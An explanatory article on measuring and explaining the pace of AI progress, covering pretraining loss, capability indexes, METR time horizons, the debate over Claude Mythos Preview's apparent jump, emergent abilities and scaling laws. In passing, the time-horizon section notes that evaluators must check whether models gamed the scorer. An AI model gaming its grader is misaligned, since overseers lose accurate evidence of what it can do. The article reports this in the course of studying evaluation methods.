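# What drives the pace of AI progress, and how well the drivers predict rapid gains

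## How AI systems are improved and how their capability is measured

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) today mostly means progress in large language models, programs that read and produce text. Developers connect these models to other software so that the models can write code, search the web or run experiments as well as answer questions. The models have improved quickly through the 2020s, and on some measures the pace picked up again in 2026. Researchers, companies and forecasters disagree about the cause. This matters because an explanation of past progress usually implies a prediction of steady gains, a lasting speed-up or a sudden leap.

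### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer splits a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the network predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as building a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor, because a program that predicts the next symbol well needs little space to record it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other methods in AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces.

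A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or complete tasks, so developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes the behaviour that led to better scores more likely. RL works best where a computer can grade the attempts, for example by running code or comparing a number with the known answer. The research group Epoch AI found that recent gains were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easiest, and gives this as a reason to be cautious about those gains.

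Developers can also use more computation after training, each time the model answers. The model may write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before answering, or make several attempts and keep the best. Software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, lets it run its own code, read the error message and try again. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, roughly divides the work into three parts: pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply that knowledge.

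All of this takes chips, data, algorithms, researchers and money, and these inputs depend on one another. Money buys chips and pays researchers. Researchers find better algorithms, but they need chips to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats a model's overall capability as depending on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a developer triples training compute and also finds a method that needs half as much compute for the same result, effective compute rises sixfold.

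Five accounts of what drives progress start from different places in this picture:

- Developers train on ever more computing power, and capability follows it along fairly regular curves that researchers call scaling laws.
- Researchers keep finding better algorithms, so the same chips yield a more capable model each year.
- Competition between companies and between countries draws money and talent into AI faster than a lone developer would choose to spend them.
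- Researchers earn pay and reputation by improving on whatever their field values and can measure, so many people chase each available gain and progress tends to come in small steps.
- AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so each improvement in AI can speed up the next one.

These are all claims about a rate, so testing them requires measuring how much better one model is than another. Researchers mostly do this in three ways.

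### Pretraining loss

The most direct measure asks how well a pretrained model predicts text that it did not see in training. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token. The evaluator shows the model "I" and notes the probability it gives to "really", then shows it "I really" and notes the probability of "like", then does the same for "chocolate". Suppose the three probabilities are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.05. The evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of each, which gives 2.30, 0.92 and 3.00, and averages them:

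$$\text{loss} = \frac{2.30 + 0.92 + 3.00}{3} \approx 2.07$$

This average is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 7.9, which means the model's predictions were on average about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.10 would have a loss of 1.84.

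A real test uses far more text and keeps it fixed, so that successive models are scored on the same predictions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for 13 of its models with a sample of its own code. Comparing models from different companies is much harder, because the loss depends on the text and on how the developer splits it. Suppose a second developer splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and its model gives "choc" a probability of 0.05 and is then practically certain of "olate". The two models predict the sentence equally well, but the second model's loss is 1.55, because the same total is now averaged over four predictions.

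The measure's larger weakness is that it leaves out what a model gains after pretraining, from RL or from reasoning at length before it answers. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) makes both objections, and points out that OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anyone who used both models would have noticed a large difference. Most of the progress in those years came after pretraining, so the loss didn't show it.

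### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, reflect the gains from every stage. Each one is useful only for a short time, because it can't separate weak models that all score near zero or strong models that all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, which Epoch AI publishes as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

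The method comes from item-response theory, which psychologists developed for exams in which different people answer different questions. In its usual form, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where θ is the ability of the test-taker, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* says how sharply the question separates those above its difficulty from those below. When θ equals *b* the chance is 50%. With θ one unit above *b*, it is 73% if *a* is 1 and 95% if *a* is 3. Ho and colleagues apply the same curve to whole benchmarks, so that θ belongs to a model, *a* and *b* belong to a benchmark, and the formula predicts the model's score. They fitted all these numbers together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can then be compared even if they never sat the same test, provided that other models link the tests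 they did sit.

The fit leaves the scale itself open. Adding the same amount to every θ and every *b* changes no prediction, and neither does doubling all of them while halving every *a*. The researchers therefore had to pin the scale down by choice, and they set one older benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, for predicted WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. The best models gained roughly 0.55 units a year. (The published index uses a different numbering.)

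A figure of 0.55 units means nothing on its own because the index has no natural unit. Ratios between rates are safer to interpret, since stretching the scale multiplies every rate by the same factor and a doubling in the speed of progress remains a doubling. But these ratios still depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Test scores can establish that one model is better than another, but not that a step from 1.6 to 1.8 is as large a gain in real ability as a step from 2.4 to 2.6.

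A single score also can't show which kinds of task a model is better or worse at. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Developers can also train a model towards particular benchmarks without improving it generally. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

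Still, ECI captures much of what pretraining loss misses, and comparing the two gives a rough estimate of how much. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He found that, when the loss of the underlying pretrained model stays the same, their ECI scores rise over time 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that is right, about half of the progress at the open frontier came without any improvement in loss, though Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

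Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, AECI, which is the main measurement left in the public text of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had deep access to the company for that study, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Like ECI, AECI has no natural unit, and it is harder for outsiders to check.

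### The time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposes rating a model by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by the time a skilled human needs to do them.

The procedure starts with people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. The model then makes six attempts at every task, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

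$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time in minutes, and α and β are numbers fitted to the model's results. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve gives *p* = 0.5. For a model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, that is 128 minutes. The same model's 80% horizon, where *p* = 0.8, is only 26 minutes. The reported time horizon can therefore differ fivefold depending on the success rate chosen.

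The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often take it for the time an AI system can work unattended. Models usually finish much faster than the humans did. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also better defined than most jobs, since each is self-contained and has a clear test of success. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who does not know the project.

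The same multiple on this scale can represent a large or a small gain in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A modest improvement could therefore move a model across this range and appear as a large jump on the chart.

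The human times are a further source of error. METR had no valid measured time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used expert estimates instead. Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more, of which five have measured times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the time in which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. Errors in human times therefore affect the estimated pace of progress much less than the estimated level. However, if METR's harder tasks went to stronger engineers, the doubling time could be off too, and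 the public data are not enough to settle this.

### The models of late 2026

A fitted curve's accuracy depends on the tasks near the point of interest, and by early 2026 the best models failed few of the tasks available. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its suite could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

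Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they require much more expert time. Four attempts at a two-hour task take a day, while four at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, not counting anyone who gives up. Testing the model also takes time. METR estimates one to two weeks or more per evaluation, partly because staff must check whether the model gamed the scorer.

In a November 2026 METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe fast gains in the skills that AI research requires, and say evaluators find these skills increasingly hard to measure. METR's new task suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks. The trend held on tasks with a checkable result. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information and puts the time horizon of recent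 models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did badly on work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these bear closely on whether AI can take over AI research, and they are the hardest to put on a time-horizon chart because people have to grade them.

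Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark results are already far from performance on ordinary work. Naam compared benchmark horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google had published for work inside the companies, and found the benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of that gap may come from the method, because converting ECI scores into horizons combines the errors of both measures. A constant gap would not change the estimated pace of progress, since every horizon would shrink by the same factor. More seriously, Naam claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, the benchmarks overstate the pace of progress as well as its level, but the evidence so far covers only four months at one company.

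## What counts as a rapid gain

AI models improve on all of these measures every year, so a gain counts as rapid only when it outpaces an earlier trend. The comparison is simplest on a scale where the earlier trend was a straight line. ECI scores have followed straight lines for years at a time. Time horizons have doubled at fairly regular intervals, so their logarithm has followed a roughly straight line.

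### Three kinds of rapid gain

Suppose the best models have been gaining *r* points a year on such a scale. Then something changes when the best score is $C_0$. Without the change, the best score *t* years later would have been $C_0 + rt$.

A jump is a one-off gain well above the earlier trend, after which the old rate may resume. If the jump is worth *J* points, the line moves up and keeps its slope:

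$$C(t) = C_0 + rt + J$$

A faster trend is a lasting rise in the rate of progress to a new, steady rate, *k* times the old one:

$$C(t) = C_0 + krt, \quad k > 1$$

Compounding acceleration is a rate of progress that keeps rising because progress itself raises it. In the simplest version, every point gained adds *g* points a year to the rate:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = r + g\,(C - C_0), \quad\text{so}\quad C(t) = C_0 + \frac{r}{g}\left(e^{gt} - 1\right)$$

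With an old rate of 12 points a year, the gains since the change might look like this:

| | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Jump of 6 points | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Faster trend, twice the old rate | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Compounding acceleration, *g* = 1 | 8 | 21 | 77 |

After six months, the jump and the faster trend have produced the same score, and compounding acceleration has barely raised the score above the old trend. After two years, the three scores are far apart. We therefore need scores from later models to tell which kind of gain one impressive model represents.

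A faster trend began in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score started rising 90% faster that April, and growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October, around the time that companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The faster rise in the ECI score lasted, and Epoch AI puts it at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without that training.

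### Gains that are only apparent

A chart can also bend upwards when AI as a whole is improving no faster than before. One cause is a change in the tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it computed AECI scores from 11 benchmarks instead of the usual 25, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 158.3. In July, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 162.1, using 40 benchmarks and a fresh fit. Most of this apparent gain of almost four points in two months comes from the change of tests, because Mythos Preview already stood at about 161 on the chart that Anthropic published in April.

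A company may also be catching up with its rivals. On Epoch AI's public index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in early February 2026, a rate of 25 points a year. However, Opus 4.5 had come out about three points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then the best model, and Opus 4.6 was only about one point behind the leader. The best score from any company rose at less than 15 points a year over the same months, which is close to its usual pace. (Each score has a 90% interval several points wide, so these rates are rough.)

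The third cause is that a model was tuned to the tests or has seen the answers. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, describes a suspicious case. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real software faults. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems and found serious defects in 59% of them, such as tests that reject correct solutions, so a model should not be able to score much above 84% without luck or memorised answers. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, ten months ahead of the benchmark's trend. To score that high, it must have passed more than half of the defective problems. Anthropic denies that memorisation is the main reason for its gains on this family of benchmarks, but that is hard to reconcile with a score so far above 84%.

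### Sizing a jump in time

Points on an index mean little by themselves, so analysts usually convert a jump into time by dividing the distance above the old trend line by the line's slope:

$$\text{lead in years} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{score predicted by the old trend}}{r}$$

Anthropic's documentation for Opus 4.7, quoted in a reader's comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, gives the numbers for Mythos Preview. A line through eight of Anthropic's leading models, up to Opus 4.6, rises by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above the line, which is about five months of progress at that rate (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years). Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later, is about 1 point above the line, which is less than a month of progress and within the margin of error.

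Mythos Preview was five months ahead of the trend line. Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, was roughly on the line, so in two months Anthropic made about as much progress as the trend's usual rate would produce in seven. Published figures for this jump differ partly because some writers report the five-month lead and others report the seven-month total.

The answer also depends on which past rate the analyst divides by. A six-point lead on the public ECI equals five months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, but a year at the older rate of 6.

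Dates matter just as much, because moving a model's date by a month changes its lead by a month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview records that staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Counting from then would lengthen the lead to about six and a half months, if the early version was as good as the final one. But *How good is Mythos?* objects that the charts date other models from general release, which Mythos Preview had not had, so a fair comparison might shrink the lead or remove it.

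### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Anthropic used what it calls a slope ratio to check whether its own progress had changed pace. Its analysts took the best AECI score of each Claude model, dropped every model that did not beat its predecessors, and fitted two straight lines to the rest, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. The analysts repeated this with each of the three preceding models as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

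*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind those figures. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6.

A one-off jump would produce much the same spread. If a model lands *J* points above the line, *d* years after the breakpoint, the slope ratio is roughly

$$1 + \frac{J}{rd}$$

For a jump of 5.8 points and an old slope of 13.6, this gives 3.6 if the breakpoint is Opus 4.6, two months earlier, and 2.2 if it is Opus 4.5, four and a half months earlier. So the test can show that Mythos Preview stood above the old line, but it can't distinguish a jump from the start of a faster trend. Anthropic said it did not know whether the new slope would continue. It also warned that few benchmarks were hard enough to place the model precisely, and that another reasonable choice of benchmarks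 could raise or lower its score.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the largest estimate. It multiplies a 4.28-fold speedup, based on the steepest slope, by the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to get about 8.6 months of progress. But that slope, 67.4 points a year, implies a gain of 11 points in two months, and the gain read off the graph was only about 8 points, which is worth six months at the old rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also estimates about six months of progress in two. Six or seven months seems the better reading of Anthropic's index, and even *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

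The jump almost disappears on the public index. Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos Preview, so *How good is Mythos?* estimated one using Epoch AI's code and the benchmark results Anthropic had released. The estimate put the model about one month ahead of the trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing SWE-bench Verified with a newer and better test, and adding some benchmarks Epoch AI leaves out, raised the estimated lead to two months.

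The two indexes use different tests. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks are internal, and Todd guesses that they lean towards coding and long tasks, while Epoch AI's index leans towards mathematics at the top end. That would favour Claude on Anthropic's index. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models score higher on software benchmarks, and lower on mathematics, than their general ECI would predict.

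I suspect the comparison group matters more than the tests.

When the same analysis converted Anthropic's own scores to the public scale and compared them with the best models from every company, the lead fell to 1.6 months. Anthropic's chart compares Claude models only with earlier Claude models, and the company had been slightly behind its competitors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released 16 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, scored 161.7 on Epoch AI's index, about the level the analysis had estimated for Mythos Preview. This evidence suggests a real jump for Anthropic and, at most, a small one for the industry.

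The scores of later Claude models fit a jump better than a faster trend, though the evidence is weak. Opus 4.8 still scored below Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 162.0, about one point above Mythos Preview's April score, whereas progress at the old rate would have added nearly six. But Anthropic refits the index with each release, and the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158 to 169. Anthropic describes the model as above the historical line and on roughly the same trend as since Mythos Preview, with no sign of further acceleration.

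The case for a jump across the industry is strongest in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had pooled the security results then available and found a lead of less than a month. Epoch AI says early comparisons looked close because some testers had used an early version of the model and scores on several benchmarks were already near the maximum. Harder tests published later revealed the gap.

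### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

A test's maximum score can hide a jump in ability, and a strict scoring rule can make gradual improvement look like a jump. Researchers have argued about the second problem since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022). The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored near zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute and then improved sharply.

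Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often creates the leap. An arithmetic answer earns credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it completes *n* steps with probability $p^n$. Suppose accuracy per step rises by ten percentage points a year:

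| Year | Accuracy per step | Success on a ten-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 90% | 34.9% |

Someone who saw only the last column would report three years of near failure and then a breakthrough. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols in the answer were wrong, and the sharp rise became smooth. In a large collection of language tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them with an all-or-nothing rule.

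This does not explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reports tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth scoring. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs split into those that learned the skill and those that did not, and the share that learned it rose gradually with scale. A researcher who trains one model at each size could therefore see a sudden leap even though the probability of learning the skill had changed smoothly.

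The assumption of independent errors is also too simple. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) found that on long tasks made of easy steps, models' accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models that could see their own earlier mistakes made more of them. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it. A change in training that stops earlier errors from causing later ones could therefore produce a real and fairly sudden gain on long tasks.

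A 2026 test shows that the scoring rule can change which gain between current models looks larger. Anthropic gave models crashes from the Firefox browser and asked them to build a working attack in a simplified setting without some of the browser's defences. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview succeeded in 1.2%, 8.8% and 70.8% of trials, so the second gain was about eight times as large as the first. If partial successes also count, the rates are 35.2%, 68.8% and 86.8%, and the second gain is only about half as large as the first. The stricter score exaggerates gains in the middle of its range, while the looser one leaves little room for further gains as models approach 100%.

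Measuring a jump in units of time removes part of the problem. In the table above, a model that reaches 90% per step in year 3 is one year ahead of schedule. Its ten-step score of 34.9% is also one year ahead, provided the analyst knows the trend is a curve. Drawing a straight line through the first three ten-step scores would make the jump look much larger.

### Thresholds in usefulness

For some purposes, the all-or-nothing score is the right one. An attacker gains little from an exploit that mostly works, and a company can't use a payroll program that is nearly correct. In such cases, a smooth improvement can suddenly change what people do.

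The time needed to check a model's work creates a similar threshold. Suppose an engineer needs 60 minutes to do a task and 20 minutes to check a model's attempt, and has to redo the task whenever the attempt fails. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, using it takes 20 + 60(1 − *p*) minutes on average, which is less than 60 only when *p* is above one third. Raising the success rate from 30% to 40% therefore turns an average loss of two minutes into a saving of four. If task and checking times are similar for many engineers, that ten-point gain could lead most of them to adopt the model at about the same time.

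Something like this may have happened with software vulnerabilities. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious ones, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI found that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. But Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, so people needed less time to check its reports. Part of the surge may also reflect spending, since Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their code.

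Thresholds like these matter most for forecasts of AI's effects, because the effects can increase suddenly even when capabilities improve steadily. AI research is a special case because its results also change how fast capabilities improve. If models became reliable enough for researchers to hand over whole experiments without checking every step, a steady gain in accuracy could speed up AI progress.

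## More computing power as a driver

The simplest explanation of AI progress is that developers keep training models on more computing power. The argument has three premises:

1. Pretraining loss falls by a predictable amount whenever training compute grows by a given factor.
2. Models with lower loss are more capable.
3. Training compute keeps growing at a steady rate.

If all three premises hold, capability rises steadily, and anyone who knows how much compute companies will use next year can roughly predict how capable next year's models will be. The evidence for the first premise is strong, but the second is only loosely true. The third is a fairly good description of the world's supply of AI chips but a much worse one of recent training runs.

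### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts pretraining loss from training compute, model size and data. The simplest version uses compute alone:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *A* and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can predict with certainty which word follows "My sister's name is". The other term is the reducible loss, which more compute can shrink.

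The exponent α is small, so the loss falls slowly. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.05} = 0.89$, a cut of about 11%. For a model with a loss of 2.0, of which 1.0 is irreducible, ten times the compute brings the loss to 1.89, and a hundred times brings it to 1.79. Halving the reducible loss takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, about a million. Steady progress therefore requires compute to multiply every year, and adding the same number of chips each year would bring smaller and smaller gains.

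Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made this idea prominent with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and split the reducible loss in two. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), start from the DeepMind formula:

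$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) and *D* is the number of training tokens. The first fraction is the error from too small a model, and the second is the error from too little data. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been building models too large for their data. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model with about the same training compute.

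Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI researchers used a scaling law to forecast the model's final loss on the company's own code. The forecast, based only on smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, was accurate.

Long extrapolations are less reliable, partly because the irreducible loss is hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues left it out of most of their fits because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. If the model in the example above had no irreducible loss, ten times the compute would reduce its loss to 1.78 instead of 1.89.

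Outsiders also can't easily check whether the newest models still follow a scaling law. The law relates loss to compute, but OpenAI's published chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka says he would still like to see it plotted against training compute. Cotra and Denain estimate that loss on the chart was falling by about 0.022 a year and recently began falling by 0.156 a year. This change doesn't by itself contradict the law, because compute or training methods may also have changed quickly.

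### From loss to abilities

Jared Kaplan, lead author on the 2020 paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. That forecast covers the model's general strength but not which abilities it will have.

One reason is that loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult step of reasoning, and a new model gives those tokens a probability of 90%, up from 1% for the old model. The new model usually gets that step right, while the old one almost always failed, but the average loss falls by only ln(90)/1000, or 0.0045. At the pace of OpenAI's models from 2022 to 2025, that is less than three months of progress. Slightly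 better predictions of punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount.

OpenAI had mixed results when it tried to predict GPT-4's abilities. Its researchers used smaller models to forecast GPT-4's success on most of a set of short programming problems, and the forecasts were fairly accurate. But on a test of judging whether a bet was wise regardless of its outcome, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Du and colleagues identified loss thresholds below which some abilities appear, but these don't solve the problem of predicting abilities in advance, because researchers found them by testing existing models. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss scale.

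Later training weakens the link further. Lower pretraining loss makes a model better if everything after pretraining stays the same, but it rarely does. According to the same article, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar pretraining losses, though OpenAI released GPT-5.5 more than a year later and it was among the strongest models in the world at release.

### GPT-4.5 as a test of scale

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, remains the clearest public test of what a large increase in pretraining achieves without much help from reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* describes two ways to improve models: scaling up unsupervised learning, which here means pretraining, and training models to reason before they answer. It presents GPT-4.5 as an example of the first.

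According to Axios, OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model yet but declined to give the model's size or training compute. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reports estimates of about ten times GPT-4's compute, which would fit a model with five times as many parameters, trained on twice as much data. Epoch AI instead used evidence about the hardware to estimate that OpenAI ran between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip did about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak, the training run took between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations. The high figure is almost five times the low one, even with good evidence about the cluster.

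GPT-4.5 improved in ways that were hard to notice. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* lists broader knowledge, a better grasp of what users want, more emotional intelligence and fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Interconnects points out that improvements in hallucination or emotional intelligence are hard to notice by chatting with a model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks", according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. The model also cost 10 to 15 times as much per token as the GPT-4o version used in ChatGPT. Axios wrote that pretraining might have reached a limit, partly because models already used nearly all the data on the public internet.

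OpenAI's later data suggest that scaling laws held for GPT-4.5, which some people had taken as proof that the laws had failed. On the company's loss chart, GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-5.2, which came out ten months later. Expectations may also have been too high. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold for each whole-numbered GPT, so a tenfold increase was only half a generation on a logarithmic scale. With an exponent of 0.05, a tenfold increase would cut the reducible loss by 11%, compared with 21% for a full generation.

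GPT-4.5 looked weak because developers had found a cheaper way to improve models. Epoch AI explains in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. New methods for training models to reason reduced the pretraining needed to reach a given performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company could spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training, or use the new methods and get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI treats the tenfold saving on pretraining as a rough figure that depends on the benchmark.

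OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and training tasks, and rivals were already ahead in coding. So in August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and was better at many useful tasks. A forecaster who knew only the two models' training compute would have ranked them in the wrong order.

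### The growth of computing power

The supply of computing power is still growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations.

Developers can also get more out of each chip. Running a model depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than the 2.6-fold rise in raw computing power. Some of this extra capacity also helps training, because in reinforcement learning the model has to attempt each task many times.

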